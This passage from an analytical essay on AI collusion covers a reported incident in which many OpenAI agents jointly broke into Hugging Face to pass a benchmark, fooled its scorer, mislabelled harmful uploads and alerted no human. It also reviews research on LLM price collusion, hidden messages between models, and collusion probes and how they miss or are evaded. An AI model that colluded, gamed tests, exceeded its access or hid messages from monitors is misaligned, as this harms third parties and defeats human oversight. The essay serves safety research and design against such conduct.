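Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One refused to take part in the attack, which it called malicious. Another carried on but left alone some machines that it could have shut down or erased. An agent also asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulating a person. So the agents could restrain each other, but in this instance the objection stopped only the email, and the break-in continued.

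A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did. According to the AI model that analysed these cases, some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone and didn't look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were the proper authority.

In the game of silence and reporting, a large number of agents should make unanimous silence like this very unlikely. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 1 percent chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would be 0.99 to the power of 1,200, or about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was far lower than 1 percent, or the agents' decisions were not independent.

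Both are plausible. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, which OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The group met Drexler's condition that there be many AIs to avoid collusion, but not his condition that they differ from one another. OpenAI also hadn't offered the agents any reward for reporting. Most of them probably never weighed silence against reporting, so the game describes their situation poorly.

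Training may explain much of the cooperation. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. If so, an agent may have treated a request on the message board much like an instruction from a legitimate colleague. That would make the behaviour easier to explain and probably easier to correct, but it would also mean that a developer can accidentally produce collusion by training models to work well in teams, a skill customers want. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI removed some details about the main model's training from the published report to protect its intellectual property.

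### Passing a test and betraying humanity

The incident was a clear case of collusion, but the evidence falls far short of showing the alliance against humans that Yudkowsky predicts.

The ExploitGym agents were all trying to pass a test that people had set them. A trick that fooled the scoring program would work for all of them, and unlike the paperclip and staple AIs, each could succeed without taking anything from the others. Their cooperation is therefore poor evidence that AIs with conflicting goals would also cooperate.

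The agents also made little effort to hide from people. They worked hard to mislead the scoring program and get past automated security checks, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contain records that an agent had altered, apparently in small trials. But they rarely reasoned about how to avoid human attention, and when they did, the reasoning was weak. In the clearest cases, agents gave harmful material an innocent description when they submitted it to Hugging Face. An AI that regarded humans as its opponents would presumably have worried more about people seeing what it did.

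The incident was still harmful. In Anthropic's break-ins, the models had at least persuaded themselves that their targets were part of an exercise. Many of OpenAI's agents recognised that Hugging Face was a real company outside their task and still joined an organised attack on it that lasted several days. Like Mythos 5, they fall somewhere between malfunction and hostility, because the harm was a side effect of trying too hard to get a good score.

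The distinction offers the engineer limited comfort. A checker could let a flaw through just because it sees the worker as a fellow agent that it can help pass a test. If her worker is rewarded for code that passes review, and the checker has learned in training to be a good teammate, the two might come to cooperate against her without any larger purpose, such as betraying humanity.

Nobody has yet observed exactly that. All the ExploitGym agents were workers, and OpenAI had not asked any of them to check on the others. A model with clear instructions to look for misconduct, and somebody to report it to, might have behaved better. Potter's models give a reason to doubt this, because they inflated scores despite clear instructions to evaluate another agent. In those experiments, though, an honest report would have led to a shutdown.

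### An investigator that had taken part

The investigation of the incident used an AI as this kind of checker. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, many of them so long that a person would need weeks to read one. They left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose copies had taken part in the attack. Most of the attackers were copies of an internal model, which the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had deactivated it.

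The investigators acknowledged that this arrangement had weaknesses. Sol made mistakes that they sometimes didn't notice for a good while, such as overlooking a large part of the data for a chart. It also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. When one agent submitted harmful material to Hugging Face under a misleading description, Sol's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second instance to review the case, and it suggested that the first had, if anything, been too harsh.

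They also considered whether Sol might be lying to them. The model had cooperated extensively with other agents in activity it knew was unwanted, and they thought reading about collusion might make it more inclined to collude. They noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. They believed a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors. But no human team could have read so much in six days, so the alternative to using Sol was to know far less about the incident.

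Sol evidently didn't cover up everything, since much of what the public knows about the attack, including how Sol's own copies behaved, comes from Sol's analysis. But the investigators could see only what Sol reported, so it could have described hundreds of offences accurately and still left out the worst.

Some of Sol's work was easy to verify. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and asked which agent had written each one. Sol found the exact step in 93 cases and a likely author in six more, and a person can check such an answer by looking at the step it cites. A report that something didn't happen is much harder to confirm. The investigators read many messages and passages themselves, and OpenAI's researchers had independently got the impression that the agents seldom tried to deceive people. Still, the finding that they rarely tried depends heavily on reports from a model that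 had joined in.

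## Collusion without open messages, and attempts to detect it

OpenAI's agents discussed their attack on a message board, so investigators could read about it afterwards. The engineer at the online shop may have less evidence. Her worker and checker could settle into a pattern that suits them both without mentioning it, or they could communicate in a way she doesn't notice.

### How sellers collude without talking

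Pricing is the best-understood case of tacit collusion, because economists can calculate what each side gains from it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied a market with two sellers whose products each cost 1 to make. If one seller charges *p*₁ and its rival charges *p*₂, the number of units the first one sells per round is

*q*₁ = 100 · *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) / (*e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + *e*^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1).

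Customers favour the cheaper product, but some still buy the more expensive one and some buy neither. In the competitive outcome, each seller chooses the price that earns it the most in a single round, given the other's price, and both charge about 1.47 and earn about 22.3. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn about 33.8 from each.

Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 without having agreed to. One could cut its price to about 1.66 and earn about 41 in the next round, a gain of roughly 7. But if the rival responds by charging the competitive price for just one round, the first seller can earn at most 22.3 in that round, a loss of about 11. The loss outweighs the gain, so when both sellers expect such a response, both keep their prices high without communicating. If they met only once, the rival couldn't respond, and each would earn more by cutting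 its price.

In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that learning algorithms can reach this arrangement by themselves. Their algorithms used Q-learning, a method that tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of the reward from each. As Fish and colleagues describe it, the algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and punished a price cut by charging low prices, which they raised again over several rounds. But the algorithms took a long time to train, and *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a summary of this research, adds that competitors might have exploited them. Many people therefore doubted that the result mattered outside the laboratory.

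### Language models as sellers

Language models need no special training to set prices, so Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds and told them to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating or mention that the rival was also an AI, and the agents could influence each other only through their prices.

The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One set stressed long-run profit, and those agents earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. The other reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, which led to lower prices. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. Average profit was 27.2, about 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopolist's.

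Fish and colleagues also looked for signs that the agents feared retaliation. The agents wrote plans for themselves after each round, and 239 of the 88,419 sentences in these plans mentioned a price war, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with one such sentence. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount.

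The agents did respond to price cuts, but far more mildly than in the price war in the example above. When a rival lowered its price by 10 cents, an agent with the first set of instructions lowered its own by about 1 cent in the next round, and one with the second set by about a fifth of a cent. So fear of retaliation is probably only part of the reason prices stayed high.

A shopkeeper who used such an agent might never find out. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't. Two shopkeepers could both get that answer and still end up overcharging their customers.

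Two models that review each other's code every day can see what the other does and respond to it, unlike a checker that examines a piece of code only once. Each could come to approve the other's work because it expects the same in return.

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*. Two agents judged each other's work over ten rounds, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it to check it properly. They sometimes accepted it anyway, and the researchers counted 229 of 480 rounds as collusive. An AI judge found only two of those rounds in which an agent put the collusion into words when explaining its verdict. Rose and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether the agents meant to collude or just judged badly.

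### Honest reasoning about a harmful plan

An official investigating a cartel can't read the sellers' minds, but an overseer can often read a model's chain of thought. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested how much this helps. They put nine models in the same kind of market, each competing against one or two copies of itself for 300 rounds and writing out its reasoning before it set a price. They measured collusion by profit:

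collusion = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

A score of 0 means the sellers earned what they would have under competition, and 1 means they earned as much as a monopolist would. A negative score means they earned less than under competition.

Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it describes what drives a model's decisions. Lee and Park measured this in two ways. First, they had a language model extract the causes and effects that each pricing agent mentioned, such as a rival's price affecting the agent's own profit, and used statistical tests to see which of these relationships appeared in the data. A score of 1 is a perfect match. Second, they compared the agent's stated stance with its actions by checking whether reasoning that sounded cooperative went with a price above the rival's last one. This score ranges from 0, for no gap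 between the two, to 1, for the largest possible gap.

| Model | Collusion, two sellers | Collusion, three sellers | Match of causes, two sellers | Gap in stance, two sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
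| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | not tested | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

For every model that had colluded, adding a third seller cut the score by about half or more. This agrees with Drexler's claim that collusion is harder with more participants, although the three-seller scores come from only six runs per model.

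The main finding is that models can collude even when their reasoning is faithful. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what drove its prices, yet still kept them above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most, and its pricing generally matched the stance in its reasoning, including when that stance was cooperative. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between how much a model colluded and how well it described the causes of its decisions.

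An overseer who looks for lies by comparing a model's reasoning with its behaviour could therefore miss collusion that the model describes openly. However, the paper's subtitle goes further than the results when it says that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have recognised the Claude models' coordination just by reading their reasoning. Their experiment shows that a test of honesty is a poor test for collusion. An overseer who reads the reasoning also has to recognise collusion, which can sound sensible. For example, any business would like to avoid a price war, and a checker might write that the worker's code is usually fine and that another objection would only delay the release.

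Mistral 7B may be a harder case. It earned slightly more than it would have under competition, even though Lee and Park found no cooperative language in the reasoning of any open-source model. But its score of 0.18 may not reflect collusion, because the measure records profits and not the reasons for them. Llama-3.1 8B persistently charged less than its product cost to make, so some of these models were bad at setting prices, and a model like that can also charge too much by mistake.

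Claude Sonnet 4.5's low score for describing causes should also be interpreted with some caution. In the three-seller run that Lee and Park show in detail, the model's price settled near the monopoly price within about 20 rounds and stayed there. When a price hardly moves, a statistical test has little chance of detecting what the price responds to.

Lee and Park recommend that regulators judge pricing agents mainly by the prices they charge. An engineer can similarly track the flaws found after her checker has approved the code, but by then those flaws are already in the product.

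### Messages hidden in ordinary text

A worker and a checker might also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text, such as the code the checker has to read.

Motwani and colleagues formally defined the problem in 2024 as secret collusion, in which AI agents communicate covertly to hide what they are doing from their overseers. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) takes it as established that models can do this and treats detection as the unsolved problem. It cites another 2024 study, which found that hidden messages can emerge when developers reward the wrong thing in training, even if nobody asked for them, and that rewording the text doesn't always remove them.

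The most recent measurement is from *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers gave three models an everyday request, a private message and a rule for hiding the message in the reply. They checked 7,200 replies and found that the models differed widely. In one set of 158 replies that verifiably contained a message, nearly all written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini recovered 157 of the messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

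On a mixed set of 72 replies, Claude recovered 5 hidden messages at first and 57 after the researchers explained what to look for, so its result doesn't mean it was incapable of reading them. Gemini's result may overstate its ability. When the researchers changed a single character of the hidden message, Gemini still gave the original in 44 of 58 cases, so it may have been filling in a likely word. All three models belong to their makers' smaller and cheaper ranges, and larger ones may well do better. The models had instructions to hide the messages, so the experiment measured their ability to do it, not how likely they would be to do it without instructions.

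Two models must agree on a method before they can exchange hidden messages. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that agents with access to tools could build working hidden channels. But when two agents had to choose a method separately, they often picked the same general approach but differed on the details. This is mildly reassuring for an engineer whose worker and checker models come from different companies. Copies of the same model might coordinate more easily, since they tend to make the same choices.

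### Reading a model's activations

If the text gives nothing away, an overseer can try to look inside the model. While a model writes, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers to infer what the model is doing. To build one, researchers record activations from agents they know to be colluding and from agents they know to be honest, and find the set of weights that best separates the two groups. A new agent's score is then

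*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … ,

where the *h*'s are its activations and the *w*'s are the probe's weights. The probe raises an alarm if the score passes some threshold.

Researchers usually report two measures of a probe's performance. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen case of collusion higher than a randomly chosen honest case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of collusion cases the probe catches when its threshold is set so that only 1 percent of honest cases trigger it. The second matters more to an engineer, who has to deal with the false alarms.

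Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a set of tests for such probes. Its main part has 50 scenarios, from fields such as medicine and law, in which four agents discuss a question and vote between two options. Each scenario runs once with four honest agents and once with some agents, usually two, instructed to confer privately and then steer the vote without being noticed. The researchers trained their probes on these votes and tested them on new situations. Six involved different kinds of sabotage or manipulation, including sabotage of code review. In another, a blackjack player counted the cards and secretly signalled to a partner during the table talk.

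The results looked excellent. On the committee votes, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.00 for all four models tested, and on the blackjack games the best method for each model reached at least 0.99. Claude Sonnet caught only 11 of the 20 colluding pairs when it read the blackjack conversations with examples of collusion as a guide.

The best method for one large Llama model caught only 38 percent of collusion on the six kinds of sabotage and manipulation, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Suppose the engineer had a probe like this and one code review in a thousand involved collusion. In 100,000 reviews, the probe would catch 38 of the 100 cases of collusion and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real.

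Some of the methods also compare the agents in a group. One subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which makes sense when two of four agents are colluding. If an engineer has only one worker and one checker and both are colluding, there is no honest agent to compare them with.

The probes did much worse when the two agents judged each other's work without having been told to collude. The best of five methods reached an AUROC of 0.73, and three were no better than guessing.

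### What the probes were detecting

In NARCBench, every colluder had instructions to collude and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instructions, whether or not the agent followed them. Mohsin and Rahman tested whether probes do this in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (November 2026). They reused NARCBench's 50 committee scenarios and wrote 36 new ones in which a board decides whether to approve code with a hidden flaw, such as a missing access check.

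Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same secret instructions as the colluders but refused to follow them. A probe that detects collusion should give these refusers low scores, but NARCBench's probe couldn't distinguish them from colluders at all. Another published detector, AcMAS, looks for agents whose internal state is unusual. Their rebuilt version of it flagged 88 percent of the colluders and 85 percent of the refusers.

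They then trained a better probe, with refusers among its examples of honest agents, and it separated the two groups perfectly. But each refuser's instructions included an extra sentence saying that the agent had decided not to take part, and the probe could have been detecting that sentence. So they had the model process the same messages again without the instructions or the private discussion, and the probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61.

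The timing of the test also made earlier results look better than they were. NARCBench scores each committee after the vote, when the colluders' votes are already part of the record. Mohsin and Rahman showed that a trivial rule, which flags anyone who voted for the colluders' option, gets an AUROC of 0.99 at that point, but can't detect colluders before the vote because there are no votes to check.

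| What made the judgement | Easier test | AUROC | Harder test | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that looks only at the votes | After the vote | 0.99 | Before the vote | detects nothing |
| AI judges reading the discussion | After the vote | 0.97 | Before the vote | 0.67 |
| NARCBench's probe | Colluders and honest agents, in NARCBench | 1.00 | Colluders and refusers | 0.46 |
| AcMAS, as rebuilt | Colluders and honest agents | 0.93 | Colluders and refusers | 0.57 |
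| Message length and other surface features | Colluders and honest agents | 0.88 | Colluders and refusers | 0.54 |
| The improved probe, committees | Colluders and refusers, with instructions | 1.00 | The same, without instructions | 0.61 |
| The improved probe, code review | Colluders and refusers, with instructions | 1.00 | The same, without instructions | 0.75 |

The drop in the last two rows may be partly an artefact, because removing the instructions left the probe with input unlike anything in its training. With two other models, the score fell only to 0.77 and 0.80. The instructions seem to account for most, but not all, of what the probe detected.

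Mohsin and Rahman also questioned the comparison between probes and monitors that read the conversation. In 57 percent of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the chosen option in public before the vote. Even a monitor that was given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5 percent of attempts at a 1 percent false alarm rate, while the improved probe caught 86 percent. The monitors that read text did badly mostly because the public messages contained little evidence of collusion, and the probe did well largely because it could detect traces of instructions that were not shown to those monitors. However, most of the attempts that left no public trace failed, and such attempts made up only 19 percent of the successful ones.

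To test whether a probe can detect an agent's own decision, the researchers gave agents identical instructions to collude and told them that the choice was theirs. By the looser of two definitions, 1,802 agents colluded and 560 refused. A probe trained on these choices can't succeed by detecting the instructions, because all the agents had them. It distinguished colluders from refusers with an AUROC of 0.73 after the researchers removed the instructions. It was still a weak alarm, as the best version caught 45 percent of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. That version was most often wrong about agents that had privately agreed to something harmless.

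In the test most relevant to a hostile AI, Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on the replies of agents that had colluded, until it pursued the same goal without instructions. In a pilot, the trained model voted for the colluders' option 96 percent of the time, while the original model never did. The improved probe separated agents trained this way from ones trained on honest replies with an AUROC of 0.995. It did nearly as well on messages they wrote before any of them had publicly argued for that option.

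This is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect a collusive aim that comes from training. But the alarm threshold from the earlier tests no longer worked. The improved probe flagged every group that contained the collusive agents, but it also flagged 21 percent of the groups trained on honest replies and 28 percent of those using the original model. The probe trained on free choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14 percent of the collusive groups. The test covered just ten scenarios, and the probes may have reacted to some trace of the training replies rather than to the goal.

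### What a detector would have to show

A probe that detects only secret instructions might still warn the engineer that an outsider had slipped instructions into the text her checker was reading. But a hostile model gets its aims from training and needs no instructions. To be reliable against one, a detector would have to find collusion that nobody had asked for, find it before the code went into the product, and count failed attempts as well as successful ones.

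The evidence is thin and inconsistent. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on another set of conversations between agents that review each other's work, and it did no better than guessing. A simple program based on the agents' word choice reached an AUROC of 0.89, because these agents discussed their collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' version of the experiment, the agents almost never mentioned their collusion when explaining their verdicts. An engineer who didn't know which kind of collusion to expect would want to monitor both the text and the activations.

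She would also need to know how often the detector was wrong. If it raised no false alarms in 3,000 honest reviews, which a busy shop could collect quickly, she could be 95 percent confident that its false alarm rate was below one in a thousand. To be equally confident that it caught at least 99 percent of collusion, she would need it to catch every one of about 300 genuine cases. Cases that clearly arose without instructions are very scarce, and even the 229 rounds that Rose and colleagues counted may be bad judgement rather than collusion.

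The detector's error rates would also have to hold on the engineer's own tasks. When Mohsin and Rahman moved their probe from committees to code review, a threshold meant to give 1 percent false alarms gave 2.5 percent. Moving it from code review to committees gave 4 percent. Resetting the threshold requires only honest examples from the new task, but she would have to check it again whenever the developer updated the model. The detector would also have to work on models that know about it. When the researchers told agents about the probe and told the colluders to evade it, the share of attempts it caught fell from 87 to 55 percent, though resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss. They didn't test agents trained to evade it.

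No detector has yet passed all these tests. Even if one did, many engineers couldn't use it, because companies that sell access to their models over the internet generally don't let customers see the activations. The developer would have to run the probe, and the engineer would have to trust the developer's report of the results. For now, a design that includes a probe has to remain safe when the probe misses collusion.

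## Designs meant to keep AI models from colluding

Since a probe may miss collusion, the engineer would do better to arrange the work so that her models can't collude or have no reason to. Drexler listed six conditions that make collusion harder: many AIs, a scheme that fails if any one AI refuses to take part, differences between the AIs, restricted communication, single decisions instead of repeated ones, and no shared knowledge of the situation. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he sketches an organisation built this way. Some AIs compete to propose plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from competing AI critics. Specialised AIs then carry out the steps while others monitor them and report to people. He argues that most of the conditions take little extra effort to meet, because anyone who wants reliable answers will consult several different systems anyway.

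### Many AIs, and one that breaks ranks

Adding AIs should help prevent collusion because each additional AI might report the others. The main cost is paying for every checker to read the same code. The best evidence comes from a pricing experiment. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) put two to five copies of a DeepSeek model in the same kind of market that Fish and colleagues used. They ran each group size ten times and stopped a run once all prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

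| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Price above competition | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | never |

Keppo and colleagues give lower percentages for the larger groups (36, 11 and 3) because they compared every price with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but the competitive price falls as more sellers join. Lee and Park put it at 1.37 for three sellers, and the same demand formula gives about 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Compared with these lower prices, adding a third seller made the overcharging worse, since all three charged what a monopolist would, and five sellers still charged about 15 percent above the competitive price. The five never settled on a price, so they may have been confused rather than colluding. Lee and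 Park's colluding models colluded less when a third seller joined, so the effect of one extra seller seems to depend on the model.

Larger groups of more recent models have also colluded. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". In July 2026, more than a thousand near-identical agents at OpenAI cooperated, and none alerted a person.

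A commenter on Drexler's post objected that dictators keep their inner circles small, because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough people for a coup. Drexler answered that defectors make large conspiracies harder even among humans, and that deliberate differences between AIs would make them harder still. The two were thinking of different kinds of conspiracy. Extra members help a coup, which needs only enough people to join, but they endanger a conspiracy that any one member can expose. The July attack was more like a coup, since the agents that stayed out of it didn't stop the rest.

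Having many checkers therefore helps the engineer only if collusion requires all of them to stay silent. She can arrange this by letting any single checker hold up the code, but then she has to deal with every checker's false alarms. If ten checkers each wrongly and independently flag 2 percent of clean code, about 18 percent of it will draw at least one objection. Requiring two objections would cut that to 1.6 percent, but a lone honest checker could then no longer stop a planted flaw.

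Keppo and colleagues also tested the effect of one uncooperative participant. When they paired a seller told to value future profits with one told to care only about the current round, prices fell from 22 to 10 percent above the competitive level. An honest checker should disrupt collusion more than the short-sighted seller did, because its objection brings in a person.

### Differences between the models

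An engineer who wants her models to differ has to decide which differences matter. Keppo and colleagues tried several, always with two sellers:

| Pair of sellers | Price above competition |
|---|---|
| Two identical language models | 22% |
| A larger and a smaller model from the same family | 21% |
| One that values the future and one that doesn't | 10% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
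| One that sees its rival's past prices and one that doesn't | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |

Models of different sizes still colluded, but more slowly. The larger model held a steady price, and the smaller one experimented for a few hundred rounds before cooperating with it. The Q-learning programs disrupted collusion because they didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices stable.

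Buying models from different companies didn't reduce collusion in the one experiment that tested this directly. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) scored collusion from 0 to 4 in markets with two sellers. Pairs of identical models averaged 2.98, and mixed pairs drawn from GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.22. So giving sellers different goals or information reduced collusion, but using models from different companies did not. Both sellers in these markets gained from high prices, regardless of which company made the models, and a worker and checker may not have such an obvious common interest.

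Engineers still have good reasons to avoid using copies of the same model. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, argues from the July attack that when one instance starts to misbehave, others of the same model are likely to follow. He recommends that a monitor always be a different model from the one it watches, ideally from a different family. Anthropic describes a test in which 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of a software project the same name. But similarity didn't always help agents cooperate. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment, which left them all worse off.

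Adam Jermyn objected to Drexler that copies have no reason to betray each other if they reason broadly enough to see that they are choosing together. He would have felt much better if developers could build a model that treated its copy as a stranger, but he didn't know how to do that. Drexler replied that some restrictions work even on copies. They can't time a joint action without a shared clock, or coordinate on anything that depends on new information without a communication channel. Overseers can also rerun a copy from a saved state under different circumstances to see whether its behaviour changes. Where Drexler's advice to count copies as a single source applies, ten checkers running the same model count as one.

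Jermyn expected that a single large model would usually beat a combination of smaller, more varied ones, and Drexler granted that this was true of some tasks. A firm that insists on variety may therefore have to give up its best checker.

### What the models can say and see

Restricting communication should prevent models from making a plan together. Jermyn doubted that anyone could restrict it for models that work over the internet, where he expected most of the money to be. Drexler answered that only one of his six conditions would fail in such cases.

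Jermyn's doubt looks well founded. Anderson notes that OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, and that the agents later set it up again. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, instances of Mythos 5 coordinated across separate runs through public code repositories. The engineer's job is easier because a checker that only reads code and lists its flaws doesn't need the internet.

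Isolation can make AIs less productive, though it is hard to say by how much. Anthropic had 45 agents that shared a forum look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and compared them with agents that each worked alone on an assigned section of code. With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21, although the group processed about four times as much text. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the sections assigned to the separate agents. Within those sections, both methods found a similar number of flaws relative to the amount of text processed, so the group may have benefited more from choosing where to look than from communicating.

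AIs that can't talk to each other can still collude if they can see what the others do. When Anthropic removed every direct communication channel from its pricing game, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. In Keppo and colleagues' market, by contrast, hiding one seller's past prices from the other cut the overcharge from 22 to 7 percent.

Drexler's condition about single decisions also includes limits on what each AI can observe, and Keppo and colleagues' model shows why the two belong together. Suppose two sellers both charge a high price, and each will return to the competitive price for good if it notices the other cheating. Let *C* be a seller's profit per round from colluding, *N* its profit from competing, and *D* its profit in a round when it secretly undercuts. The rival notices with probability *ρ*, and the seller values each round's profit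 at *δ* times that of the round before. Colluding then pays if

*δ* ≥ (*D* − *C*) / ((*D* − *C*) + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)).

In Fish and colleagues' market, *C* is 33.8, *N* is 22.3 and *D* is about 41. If the rival always notices undercutting, *δ* has to be at least 0.39 for collusion to hold. The minimum rises to 0.56 if the rival notices half the time, and to 0.86 if it notices one time in ten. When there is no next round, *δ* is 0 and colluding doesn't pay.

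The experiment supports this, since two sellers told to care only about the current round charged the competitive price. However, they could still see up to 100 rounds of history, so the experiment tested a change in their goals without removing their memory. The engineer can go further and start a new instance for every review, with no memory of earlier reviews and no information about what happened to the code. But such a checker never becomes familiar with the shop's software, and it may miss a flaw that a worker has spread over several changes. A fresh start also prevents only collusion that relies on future rewards or retaliation, and two models with the same aims can collude without either.

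### What the models know

Drexler's remaining condition is to keep the AIs ignorant of facts they would need to collude, such as who wrote the code and who else is checking it. One of his supporters argued that a model given a single question without context can't tell whether it is in training or in use, so it can't know when deception would be safe.

Jermyn objected that large language models learn from much of the text ever written and so share much of their knowledge. Drexler accepted that for some high-performing models this one condition would add nothing to safety. He also allowed that a superintelligence might infer from very little evidence that others like it existed. But he thought it would also infer that it was surrounded by systems unlike itself, some of them its adversaries, and would conclude that collusion was too risky. That may be so, but only if the designer has provided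 those differences and adversaries.

Dividing information among agents can make their work much worse. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. All four agents knew the facts that favoured the wrong option, but the facts that would have changed their minds were split among them. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups running the other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A firm that splits information among its checkers to prevent collusion may therefore get worse reviews.

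### Debate between two AIs

In a 2018 paper, *AI safety via debate*, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed making two AIs compete. The AIs take turns arguing for opposing answers, a human judge decides which was more convincing, and training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose. In a small test, an image classifier acted as the judge and saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy was 59 percent when the pixels were random and 89 percent when two competing search programs chose them.

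This kind of debate is zero-sum. If the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1, no agreement about the verdict can make both AIs better off, so neither has anything to offer the other within the debate.

But a prize outside the debate can give the two AIs a common interest again. Suppose one AI defends code with a hidden flaw, the other could win by exposing it, and the flaw's survival is worth *W* to each of them. By staying silent, the second AI gets −1 instead of 1, so in a single debate it will do so only if *W* is more than 2. If they debate many times and take turns losing, each wins half the time, as it would against an equally good honest opponent. Silence then doesn't lower either AI's average score, so any prize, however small, is enough. Giving the debaters no memory of earlier debates would make it much harder for them to take turns.

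Debate also meets few of Drexler's conditions. It has only two participants, and developers would normally train them by having one model argue against itself. And training AIs to compete doesn't guarantee that they will oppose each other. Anderson reports that, after training partly meant to make it resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie and form illegal cartels in a simulated contest between vending businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

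In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a successor called prover-estimator debate. It addresses a different weakness, that a dishonest debater can build an argument so tangled that finding the error takes far more computing than building the argument. One AI breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. Under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. The design still requires each AI to be trying to win, so it doesn't remove the problem of an outside prize.

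In a discussion of "open agency", the approach of dividing work among many limited AI systems, one commenter sided with Drexler on large groups and with Yudkowsky on pairs. The commenter expected that in an unconstrained two-player game, such as debate, the probability of collusion would approach 1 as the AIs became superintelligent. No experiment has tested this prediction.

The same commenter suggested giving AIs jobs in which they can affect how fast an answer arrives but not whether it is correct. For example, a program looking for the shortest delivery route can rule out groups of routes once it has proved that none of them beats the best one so far. An AI might suggest where to look first. Bad suggestions would slow the search but wouldn't make the program accept a wrong answer, so AIs in this role have very little to collude about. To use this in code review, an engineer would have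 to define precisely what counts as a flaw. That is feasible for a rule such as "no refund exceeds the original payment", but much harder for "nothing in here is malicious".

### A checker without goals

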